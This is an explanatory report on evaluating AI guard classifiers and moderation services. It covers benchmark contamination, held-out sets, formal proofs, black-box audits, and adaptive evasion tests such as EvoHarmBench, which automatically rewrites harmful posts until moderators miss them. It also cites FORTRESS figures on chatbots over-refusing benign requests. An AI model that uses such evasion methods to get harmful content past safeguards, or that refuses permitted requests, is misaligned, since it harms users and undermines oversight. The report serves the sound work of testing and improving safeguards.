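The release contains item numbers, labels and each model's verdicts, but none of the text. Leaving out the text does more to respect the benchmarks' licences than to prevent misuse, since anyone can fetch the text of the open benchmarks and pick out the items a given model missed. Hu acknowledges that the results could help someone choose a moderator that is weak on a particular harm. The additional risk is small, because the items were already public and anyone can download and test most of the moderators.

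### Public and unseen prompts

The benchmarks in Safety-Flag are also available to developers, who may have trained on them. Two of the four guard classifiers, WildGuard and Aegis, had training data that overlapped with the benchmarks of the same name, so Hu reported those results separately.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tried to measure how much guard classifiers' accuracy depends on familiarity with the prompts. He tested ten classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 he created for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. Young concluded that all the models did substantially worse on unseen prompts, and suggested that the models may have seen some of the public ones in training.

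The comparison isn't fair as it stands, because about 500 of the public prompts were benign and only 10 of the new ones were. Most of the guards handled the benign public prompts easily. A guard that lets nearly everything through would do much better on the public set even if it had never seen either set. Young's published totals can be used to estimate how three of the guards did on harmful prompts alone. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the 10 benign new prompts.

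| | Public prompts, all | New prompts, all | Public prompts, harmful only | New prompts, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

These estimates are approximate, partly because Young's list of sources adds up to 100 more prompts than his stated total. Even so, the gaps for Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian disappear, while the gap for Qwen3Guard remains above 50 points. The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points, far too small to explain the Qwen3Guard gap.

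The cause is less clear. The public prompts tend to state a harmful aim openly, while the new ones often leave it implicit, so the new ones would probably be harder even for a classifier that had seen neither set. Young also wrote prompts in styles that he expected to succeed. He accepts that the results don't prove that the public prompts were in the training data. To separate familiarity from difficulty, a tester would need new prompts from the original writers, following their original instructions.

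A classifier's result on a fixed test suite also depends on the items and instructions used. The 8B version of Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items in Hu's test and 78% in Young's. Young worded the instructions for ShieldGemma-2B seven ways, and its accuracy ranged from 49% to 69%. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the balance between misses and false positives reversed in 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

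### How training spoils a test

A simple formula shows how much training on a public suite can flatter a classifier. If the true miss rate is m, and the classifier has memorised a share q of the harmful test items, the measured miss rate is

(1 − q)·m

A classifier that misses 20% of hateful posts will appear to miss only 5% if it has memorised three-quarters of the test.

This can happen without any intention to cheat. Developers collect training data from the internet, which includes public test suites. They may also write extra training sentences resembling the tests their model failed, as Röttger and colleagues suggested. This is a sensible repair, but it makes the same tests less informative afterwards. That is likely to happen sooner when a suite shows developers precisely what to fix.

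A held-out set avoids this by keeping its items secret from developers and the public. MLCommons, a non-profit that runs industry benchmarks, uses one to test chatbots on prompts about 12 types of hazard. The same design would work just as well for classifiers. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that MLCommons collected 24,000 prompts and randomly divided them into a practice set and an official set of equal size. One-tenth of the practice set is public, and developers can request the rest. The official set is confidential, and MLCommons has reserve prompts to replace some of its items if developers' systems seem to have adapted to them.

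The random split solves the problem with Young's comparison. Both sets contain the same mixture of prompts, so difficulty can't explain why a system does much better on the practice set. The size of the sets also makes small gaps easier to detect. For a system that fails on 20% of prompts, two independent sets of 12,000 can reveal a gap of about one percentage point, compared with about five points for two sets of 500.

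*FORTRESS*, by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, describes a test set from the AI data company Scale AI. It has 1,010 prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, which human experts wrote to test the safeguards of AI models. Scale AI has published 500 of them and keeps the other 510 private so that models trained on the test prompts don't distort the results. Its *Fortress* leaderboard gives each model a single risk score. Separate scores for the public and private prompts would be more useful, because a gap between them would be the best sign that a developer had trained on the public ones.

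FORTRESS also pairs each harmful request with a benign one on a similar subject, much as HateCheck did with sentences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had an average risk score of 13 out of 100 but refused 21% of the benign requests. DeepSeek R1 refused only 0.5% of them and had a risk score of 74.

### The limits of secrecy

Even if the prompts are secret, developers can game a benchmark if they can obtain its marking system. MLCommons marks chatbots' answers with a group of AI models, some of which are guard classifiers. A developer with a copy of this system could build it into a chatbot and block every answer that would lose marks. The chatbot would get a perfect score without being perfectly safe, so MLCommons doesn't reveal which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts.

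However, outsiders can't check the marking, and it is often wrong. For its draft test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past an AI model's safeguards, MLCommons reports that its evaluator marked 17.1% of unsafe answers as safe and 29.7% of safe answers as unsafe. If the second rate held for ordinary answers, a chatbot that gave only safe answers would still appear to fail about three times in ten. MLCommons considers the error rates too high for important decisions.

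Private test sets also make it hard for two organisations to know whether they have tested the same thing. MLCommons has since published a classification of jailbreaks by how they work, which it emphasises is not a benchmark. With a shared classification, organisations could compare what their tests cover without exchanging prompts.

A held-out set can also leak through normal use. When a tester sends prompts to a model on its developer's servers, the developer receives a copy, which Ghosh and colleagues list as one way a benchmark can fail. Developers can learn from scores alone, too. If a company submits 20 versions of a classifier and keeps the one with the best result, it has partly fitted the classifier to the hidden items without seeing any of them. Limiting the number of submissions and reporting scores in broad grades both slow this down.

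MLCommons prohibits some of this. Developers may not, for example, train a chatbot to refuse all questions on the test's subjects, and those who break the rules risk a permanent ban. But even with these rules, a fixed list of questions can't represent every kind of attacker. Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert who adapts to a particular system would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers.

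### Proving that a region is safe

A held-out set checks only the items in it, however large it is. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but only if someone can define which inputs the classifier should flag. For pictures, the definition can include every image that differs from the original by no more than a tiny amount in each pixel. Sentences have no obvious equivalent, because changing a single word can reverse the meaning. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining a region inside the classifier instead.

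A classifier built on a language model first turns a text into a long list of numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point. Texts with similar meanings tend to have points close together. The final layer multiplies each coordinate by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. The sigmoid function converts this sum into a score between 0 and 1. A higher sum always gives a higher score, so the point with the lowest sum in a region also has the lowest score.

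Suppose that a classifier uses only two coordinates, with weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0. The harmful examples lie in a box centred on (1, 0.5), which extends 0.2 to either side of the centre in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. The first coordinate therefore runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and the second from 0.4 to 0.6. Because the second weight is negative, the sum is lowest where the first coordinate is smallest and the second is largest:

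2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0

If the threshold for the sum is 0, the classifier flags every point in the box, including all those that nobody has tested. For a centre c, half-widths h, weights w and bias b, the general rule is

lowest sum = Σwᵢcᵢ + b − Σ|wᵢ|hᵢ

In the example this is 1.5 − 0.5, which again gives 1.0. The calculation goes through the coordinates once, so it is quick even with thousands of them.

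A threshold of 0 for the sum is the same as a threshold of 0.5 for the final score. If the developer raised the score threshold to 0.8, the sum would have to be above about 1.39. The classifier would still flag the centre of the box, where the sum is 1.5, but not the worst corner, so the proof would fail.

A failed proof doesn't always mean that a harmful text gets through. Suppose the tester drew the same box around just two examples, at (0.8, 0.6) and (1.2, 0.4). Their sums are 1.4 and 1.6, so a classifier with a threshold of 1.3 would flag both. The proof would still fail, because the sum at the corner (0.8, 0.4) is 1.2, even though neither example is there. With thousands of coordinates, the worst corner is where every coordinate takes its least favourable value at once, and perhaps no real text does that.

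### What the proofs found

Kezins and colleagues trained three guard classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For each classifier, they drew one box around the points for 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about social groups, and rotated it to fit the points more tightly. They also tried several smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts. The proof failed for all three classifiers, with both the single box and the smaller ones. It still failed when the researchers lowered the thresholds for BERT and GPT-2 enough to catch all 100 harmful texts in a small test set.

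This result is less serious than it sounds. The researchers also ran the classifiers on the texts they had used to build the boxes. Some scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below any of the thresholds, which the researchers took as confirmation that the weaknesses were real. But a single box contains all the examples used to build it, so one missed example is enough to make the proof fail. In that case the proof added nothing to what an ordinary test had found. A few wrong labels among 10,000 texts could also have made the proof fail.

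Even if the proof had succeeded, most harmful texts would have been outside the region it covered. When the researchers checked the single box for Llama-3.1-8B against harmful texts they hadn't used to build it, the box contained only 23% of them. Using several boxes raised this to at most 28%.

The researchers' second method replaces the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the harmful points, and calculates what share of each distribution the classifier would flag. Suppose that the two coordinates in the earlier example vary independently around the centre, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1. The sum then has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of

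√(2² × 0.2² + 1² × 0.1²) ≈ 0.41

The classifier would flag more than 99.9% of this distribution at a score threshold of 0.5, and about 61% at 0.8. These percentages are more informative than the box, which only passes or fails.

| | Score threshold | Share of modelled harm flagged | Accuracy on 200 test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, balanced threshold | 0.37 | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-2, lower threshold | 0.15 | 98% | 58.5% |
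| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 98.5% |
| BERT, balanced threshold | 0.48 | 55% | 90% |
| BERT, lower threshold | 0.13 | 100% | 70.5% |

The balanced threshold is the one that best balanced misses against false positives on the test texts. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was the same as the lower threshold. At the balanced thresholds, GPT-2 has the best guarantee and the worst accuracy, partly because it flagged 25 of the 100 harmless test texts. BERT reached 100% only at a threshold where it flagged 59 of them. The guarantee doesn't account for these false positives. The percentages also depend on how closely the bell-shaped distributions match the points for real texts, which nobody knows exactly.

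All these proofs concern only the final layer and do not cover how the rest of the model turns text into points. If someone rewords a hateful post, its point may move outside the region the proof covers. Rewording caused many of the changed verdicts that Achara and Chhabra found, so the proofs leave out one of the most important weaknesses.

### Are proofs safer to publish?

Verification results seem safer to publish than red-teaming results because verification can expose a weakness without producing a text that gets past the classifier. According to Kezins and colleagues, nobody can convert a failing point back into the words that would produce it, and such words may not exist. An attacker therefore has no text to copy, but the developer also has no example to learn from and can't be sure there is a fault to repair. A failing point helps an attacker less than a named class of weakness does,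 because it doesn't indicate what kind of text to try.

To explain why a proof failed, Kezins and colleagues looked for harmful texts with low scores and included some examples in an appendix. Publishing these examples carries the same risks as publishing any other misclassified texts. They are also the part of the results that a developer could use most directly.

An attacker who has the model file may also be able to use information about where the classifier is weak, even without an example. Kezins and colleagues think direct exploitation would be difficult, but they still advise companies to treat the results for classifiers in use as sensitive. A company could follow this advice by publishing the method and a successful proof while keeping the failing regions private. Readers would also need to know which harmful texts the company used to define the region, because the company could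 make a proof succeed by leaving out the texts its classifier misses.

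## Outside audits of deployed moderation services

An outside auditor can choose the test texts without the company's agreement. In a black-box audit, the auditor sends content to a live service and sees only its output, usually a score or a decision to block. The auditor cannot see the model, its training data or the instructions for the people who labelled that data. The advantage over testing a surrogate is that the results describe a system websites are using.

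### Five commercial classifiers

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five classifiers that other websites can connect to: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. They sent more than five million queries, all in English, between March and August 2024. The texts came from four public collections with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless items. Civil Comments and HateXplain mostly contain explicit hate, such as slurs and threats. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, expressed through stereotypes, sarcasm or insinuation. The table gives the error rates for one collection of each type.

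| | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

All five classifiers missed more hate in SBIC than in Civil Comments. Google's missed the least in both, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless texts. It did worst on 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless. It flagged 385, so at least 185 of those were harmless.

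Amazon's low error rates on Civil Comments may overstate its accuracy. In *Watching the Watchers*, the same team's earlier pilot on four of the services, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) suspected that Amazon had trained its classifier on this collection. The pilot and the later audit shared much of their data, so the pilot doesn't independently confirm the audit. Perspective may have had a similar advantage, because its developer, Jigsaw, published Civil Comments. Jigsaw's documentation reports an AUC (the chance that a classifier scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one) of 0.97 to 0.99. The auditors measured 0.97 on Civil Comments but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three collections.

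### Changing only the group

Comparing error rates between groups can mislead, because the texts about one group may be harder to classify or have less reliable labels. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they changed only the group named in a sentence. For example, "My neighbour is Muslim" and "My neighbour is Christian" should get the same score. They drew up 34 pairs of neutral terms, each matching a marginalised group with a dominant one, and used them to make 25,738 sentence pairs from templates and 9,190 from real posts in HateXplain.

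For most marginalised groups, sentences got higher hate scores than the same sentences about the dominant group, although many of the gaps were small. The largest gaps were for LGBTQ people, with an average of 0.24 for the term "gay". With a gap of that size, a harmless sentence that scored 0.30 about a straight person would score 0.54 about a gay person, above a threshold of 0.5. Sentences with terms for Latin American people usually scored slightly lower than those with "white". OpenAI's classifier had the smallest gaps overall.

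Training data probably explains much of this. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing one of the neutral terms for a marginalised group had a hate label, so a classifier trained on similar posts could learn to treat the group's name as a sign of hate.

The researchers also masked words in misclassified texts to measure how much each word contributed to the score. Group names were among the biggest contributors to false positives. Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses. Depending on the service, implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the misses, and neutral sentences that named a group made up 6% to 27% of the false positives. Other false positives included replies that argued against hate and slurs that members of a group had reclaimed. The two readers also disagreed with some of the original labels, judging 7% to 12% of the supposed misses not to be hateful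 and 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives to be hateful.

### A chat room without an audience

Websites that use these five classifiers decide for themselves what to do with a score. An audit of a platform's own filter can also record what the platform does. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, audited AutoMod, which filters live chat on the streaming site Twitch. They had searched 43 large platforms for one with adjustable machine-learning filters where they could post hateful messages that nobody else would see. On Twitch they could open their own channels and keep other viewers out.

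One bot posted the messages, a second read the chat as a viewer would and recorded which messages got through, and a third collected Twitch's notices about blocked messages, including the reason for each block. The researchers started with more than 107,000 comments from four public collections and sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025.

With its filters for discriminatory content at their strictest, AutoMod let through 78% of the hateful messages. On the two collections of implicit hate, it let through 93% and 94%. It also blocked 16% of the harmless messages. On DynaHate, a collection designed to fool classifiers, it did no better than chance, blocking 41% of the hateful messages and 41% of the harmless ones.

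These figures don't mean the task was impossible. When the researchers gave several general-purpose language models Twitch's guidelines and asked them to classify a set of messages, the models caught more than 70% of the hateful ones. The comparison leaves out speed and cost, which matter more in a live chat than in most other settings.

### Slurs as a diagnosis

Shukla and colleagues tested what triggered AutoMod by taking 110 hateful, slur-free messages it had missed and replacing the ordinary name of the targeted group with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all 110.

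The researchers also tested whether AutoMod blocks harmless uses of sensitive words, since Twitch's guidelines allow these words when someone clearly uses them in an empowering way. They took 20 sensitive fragments and had a language model write harmless sentences around them, some of which taught readers about a word or used it with pride. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

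Together, the two results suggest that AutoMod responds more to particular words than to what a message says about people. Neither would prove much alone. A slur makes a hateful message worse, so even an excellent classifier should react to it. The harmless sentences all contained words that the researchers had picked for being sensitive, so the 89.5% figure can't be generalized to ordinary chat. The errors in the main test also fit a focus on particular words, since about 90% of the missed messages contained no swear words, while 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages that AutoMod blocked contained them.

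This diagnosis is more useful to Twitch than the 22% figure. It suggests that a longer list of banned words would catch few of the missed messages and block more of the harmless ones, and that AutoMod needs examples of hate without slurs and of slurs without hate. The diagnosis reveals little to attackers, because earlier tests, including HateCheck, had already found that classifiers rely on keywords. Shukla and colleagues told Twitch about their findings before publishing them.

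### Why audits disagree

Achara and Chhabra tested three of the services also covered in *Lost in Moderation* (OpenAI's, Google's and Jigsaw's) and one from the AI company Clarifai. They found OpenAI's the least fair of the four and Google's the fairest, almost the reverse of what Hartmann and colleagues found. OpenAI's verdicts also changed the most when Achara and Chhabra reworded the comments. Both teams used comments from the same Jigsaw collection, so the choice of texts can't fully explain why their fairness results differ.

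The main reason is probably the fairness measure. Achara and Chhabra used demographic parity, which doesn't depend on whether a verdict is right. Suppose one classifier flags 60% of the harmless comments about each of two groups, while another flags 5% for one group and 15% for the other. The first has perfect parity on these comments, but people in both groups would be better off with the second. Google's classifier resembles the first because it flags so much. Achara and Chhabra also used a stricter measure, which compares only comments that portray the groups in a similar light. That measure doesn't depend on whether the verdicts are right either. They noted that Google's service flagged more than the others, and that some of its 16 categories may have little to do with safety.

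An audit's results also depend on the threshold it uses. *Lost in Moderation* found that Perspective missed 75% of the hateful ToxiGen statements, even though its AUC of 0.83 means it usually scored hateful statements above harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful statements. A website that chose its own threshold could therefore get much better or much worse results from Perspective than the audit did.

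A system's policy can also differ from the labels used to test it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested newer systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labelled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. Some of the disagreement arises because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a classifier can't tell from the text alone. ShieldGemma's policy also names racial slurs as a violation. When the researchers added that reclaimed language was allowed, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the change made ShieldGemma more lenient but not much better at telling the two apart.

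Finally, a service may change between two audits. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results, but results can change greatly over a longer gap. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users a way to keep the old version. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other researchers rescored a public collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which reduced the toxic total by 49%. OpenAI's moderation model can also change while keeping the same name. Jigsaw is closing Perspective on 31 December 2026, and nobody will be able to repeat the audits of it after that. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, which will help with comparisons, but researchers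 won't be able to find out how it would have scored a new sentence.

### What the answers leave out

A black-box audit can show which words change a score, but not how the classifier came to depend on them. If a classifier flags too many posts in African-American English, for example, the cause could be the training texts, the people who labelled them or the instructions those people received, and each would need a different fix. The Twitch audit had a similar problem. Some messages, mostly ones with slurs, reached neither the viewer bot nor the bot that recorded AutoMod's blocks. The researchers suspect that a site-wide list of banned words removed them first. If so, that list may explain part of what looks like a weakness in the machine-learning filter.

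Testing a classifier on its own also leaves out the people who review its decisions. Reviewers may restore a post the classifier wrongly flagged or remove one it missed, but only if there are enough of them. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated how far moderators could reduce people's exposure to hateful tweets. At the staffing levels the platform had reported, the reduction was meaningful in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". Users could therefore see very different amounts of hate in two languages even if the classifier missed the same share of it in both.

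An audit with prepared texts also can't show how often real users get past a classifier. To calculate that rate, the auditor would need to know how many people tried, including those who gave up, but sees none of them. Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions, lets outsiders get somewhat closer. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Gummadi, Weber and Dash (2026) compared those decisions with their own labels and estimated a precision of 84% and a recall of 22%. This recall figure describes a random sample of real posts, whereas AutoMod's 22% depends on which datasets the researchers chose. The Bluesky figure still doesn't measure how often people evade moderation, because most people who wrote the missed posts were probably not trying to evade anything.

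### How much access auditors need

For these reasons, Hartmann and colleagues want companies to give researchers more access, including access to a model's weights, the numbers it uses to turn text into a score. An auditor with the weights could examine how a classifier processes a group's name instead of inferring it from a million answers. If the auditor also had the training data, they could check whether the name appeared mostly in hateful examples.

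Companies may object that such access would expose trade secrets and help people evade moderation. This objection is serious for weights, because a leaked copy would allow unlimited private testing. It is much weaker for labelling instructions, version history, recommended thresholds and error rates for each group. These would explain many of the failures above without giving anyone a method for getting a particular post through. Hartmann and colleagues point to Perspective as proof that a company can be more open, since Jigsaw published some of its training data and advice on thresholds. They didn't measure whether this made evasion easier.

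A company could also keep the weights on its own machines and run the auditor's analysis there. The auditor would have to trust the company to use the same model as its live service, but could check this by sending a sample of texts to both and comparing the scores. Openness is harder where privacy is at stake, because to judge posts in context, an auditor needs to know who wrote to whom.

### Terms of service and query limits

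Shukla and colleagues audited Twitch without the company's help and broke its terms of service by posting hateful messages, even though nobody outside the team saw them. They relied on *Sandvig v. Barr*, a 2020 United States court case that they read as protecting such research. The team kept within Twitch's message limit, but Twitch still banned their bots, and they ended up creating 30 developer accounts.

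Limits on queries need not prevent an auditor from measuring simple error rates. Perspective allowed one query a second, so an auditor could score the roughly 105,000 texts in *Lost in Moderation* once in about 29 hours. The paper's word-by-word analysis took longer, with two weeks of requests to Perspective and Microsoft. Microsoft charged $0.40 per 1,000 queries, or $400 for a million, which a university can probably afford more easily than a small charity. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) proposes a way to audit language models for fairness with fewer queries. Limits also slow attackers, so companies have a good reason to keep them for the public and raise them for known researchers, as Jigsaw did on request.

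### Access and audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers some rights that a platform can't remove through its terms of service. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU population use each month. These companies must assess the risks of their services, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and explain their algorithms to regulators (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the list of platforms and ChatGPT to the list of search engines.

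The rules on researcher access fit moderation classifiers poorly because they apply to large platforms and not to the companies that supply the classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues found that Jigsaw had no duty to give researchers access, even though Google did. The designation of ChatGPT doesn't obviously extend to the moderation endpoint that OpenAI offers to other developers.

Article 40(12) of the Act entitles eligible researchers to data that is already public on a platform. They could use it to look for violating posts that have stayed up, but not to examine posts that a classifier has removed. For those posts, or for the classifier's scores, they would have to request non-public data under Article 40(4), which took full effect only in October 2025 (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

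Even public data has been hard to get. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, and found that it had accepted only 4.7% of their requests. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one research organisation access. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the ruling allows researchers to sue in the country where they are based. In July the Commission accepted X's promise to provide free access and to state in its terms that eligible researchers may collect public data automatically. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) warned that only new applications would show whether X keeps that promise.

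Requests for non-public data go through a national regulator, often Ireland's because most of the companies have their EU base there. The regulator vets the researchers and sends the company a formal request, which the company can ask to amend. A mediator may then get involved. The regulator keeps monitoring the researchers and can withdraw their access. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a 2026 guide by the law firm Matheson, reported that the Irish regulator had not yet used this power. The procedure could address the security objection, since the regulator checks who receives the data and considers the company's concerns about confidentiality, but it will be slow.

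The Act's independent audits take place every year, and the platform pays for them. Even so, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, after the site again refused to check the age of all its visitors. But some of the 2026 reports were still unpublished on 1 December, and Scott and Jahangir (2026) caution in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the reports compare companies with the Act's requirements and don't establish whether users are safe. A platform could pass such an audit with a classifier that misses most implicit hate, if its risk-management procedures were in order. Auditors can also struggle to establish which system they are assessing. According to Stravato Emes (2026) in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, TikTok's auditors couldn't verify whether the company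 had modified its systems during the period under review.

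## Tests that adapt to the classifier

The audits of Perspective, AutoMod and the other services used texts that researchers had prepared in advance, so they tested only a user's first attempt. A real user whose post disappears can change it and try again, and a classifier that catches a hateful message may miss the new version. An adaptive test bases each new attempt on the classifier's earlier verdicts, as a persistent user could.

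The invented forum shows how much this can matter. Its estimate of 14% for eventual success in English assumed that later attempts had the same chance as the first. Suppose instead that people learn from the first block, and that each later attempt has a 40% chance. With a first-attempt miss rate of 10% and 30% of blocked users trying again, the share who eventually succeed is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.40 / (1 − 0.30 × 0.60) ≈ 23%

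The forum would exceed its limit of 20% even though the result of its fixed test hadn't changed.

### How users respond to a block

Some users adapt to moderation. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) describes how communities that promoted eating disorders moved to variants of Instagram's banned tags. Posts under the variants mentioned self-harm and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community. On the gaming platform Roblox, *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examined 12,612 messages from 94 users and found people changing their language to get past the chat filter. A small group of users accounted for most of the moderated messages. The researchers looked for users with at least seven masked messages, so their sample can't show how common evasion is.

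Most people probably don't persist. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) studied 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit and found that at least three-quarters of the users were not moderated again after the first time. However, a post that gets past the moderators leaves no moderation event, so the study's definition of compliance includes successful evaders as well as users who started to follow the rules.

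A randomised experiment on Reddit gives better evidence of what people change. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) reports on 97,616 users, some of whom received a warning or a block while drafting a post that broke a community's rules. Those users submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours. Other members reported their posts less and upvoted them more, which suggests that most of the changes were real improvements. But many of the rules concerned things like ending a title with a question mark, which few people have a reason to evade.

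An adaptive test can estimate what a determined user could achieve, but a platform needs other evidence to estimate how many such users it has.

### Two conditions for success

Anyone can get a post past a classifier by making it harmless or unreadable. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) measured the trade-off between evading detection and remaining understandable for algospeak, the coded wording people use to avoid moderation. The researchers produced 700 English examples about COVID-19 misinformation and tested seven language models on several degrees of alteration. As the wording moved further from the original, the models detected less of the misinformation but also understood the altered terms less well. Human readers who know a community's vocabulary might understand more than the models did.

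A tester should therefore count an attempt as successful only if the classifier misses the item and a reader still recognises the harmful meaning. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, turned these conditions into two measures. For each item, b is 1 if the moderator misses it and 0 if the moderator flags it, while c runs from 0 to 1 and rates how much of the harmful meaning remains. For n items,

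score = (1/n) Σ b·c

success rate = share of items with b = 1 and c ≥ 0.5

Here is an example with four items:

| Item | Missed (b) | Meaning preserved (c) | b·c | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | No |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | No |
| D | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |

The moderator missed three of the four items, a raw miss rate of 75%. The score is 1.8 / 4 = 0.45, and the success rate is 50%, because item B had lost most of its meaning.

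The score and the success rate can move in opposite directions. If a moderator misses two items with meaning values of 0.6 each, the score is 0.6 and the success rate is 100%. If the values are 1.0 and 0.4 instead, the score rises to 0.7 but the success rate falls to 50%. EvoHarmBench's program optimizes for the score, while the main results use the success rate, so the program may not reach the highest possible success rate.

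### EvoHarmBench's results

Jian and colleagues started with 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. All had escaped moderation until users reported them. Content-moderation specialists labelled the posts, and software sorted them into 229 clusters of up to 25 similar posts. The program then rewrote each cluster over 12 rounds. After every round it measured the score for the whole cluster and kept a change of approach only if that score went up.

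The researchers tested thirteen moderators. Seven were leading general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which followed written moderation instructions. The other six came from three small models, each tested before and after fine-tuning. The average success rate was 80.3% against the leading models, ranging from 73.0% to 88.8%, and 91.2% against the small ones.

The leading models missed 38.4% of the original posts, and rewriting the posts more than doubled that rate. Even the 38.4% is higher than a platform should expect on ordinary violations, because every post in the collection had already gotten past a real moderation system.

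Success rates varied widely by type of content. Against the leading models, the success rate was 62.5% for abuse and 91.7% for pornography. Against GPT-5.5, the program succeeded with only 46.8% of the abusive posts but with 97.7% of the posts about gambling and fraud. The average success rate was above 80% in 139 of the 229 clusters, so the classifiers' failures were not confined to a few unusual posts.

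Fine-tuning the small models on 5,000 ordinary posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful, had little consistent effect:

| | Success rate before fine-tuning | Success rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Repeated runs on a subset of clusters had a standard deviation of less than one point, so the changes for Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite may be real, but they go in opposite directions. More examples of ordinary violations apparently don't prepare a model for someone who reacts to its verdicts. Retraining on the rewritten posts might work better, but this experiment didn't test it.

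### What the 80% measures

The success rate depends on the attacker as well as the moderator. The main results used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the rewriter. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, the success rate was 73.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 39.9% for Qwen3-32B and 12.3% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's rate was low mainly because it refused, added warnings or wrote posts that followed the rules. A low rate in an adaptive test may therefore mean that the classifier is strong, or that the rewriter was weak or often refused the task.

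EvoHarmBench's attacker also has advantages that most users lack. It receives the moderator's written reason for each verdict, while a user may learn only that their post was removed. It makes about 60,000 rewrites for each moderator (twelve rounds on 5,002 posts), which a live service would probably detect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) excluded proprietary AI models from a similar test partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions.

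More attempts raise an attacker's chance of success even when the attacker learns nothing from them. If each independent attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 1%, this reaches 98% after 392 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used this calculation to criticise a jailbreak study that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. The study counted the first method as successful if any of 392 attempts worked, but allowed the second only one attempt.

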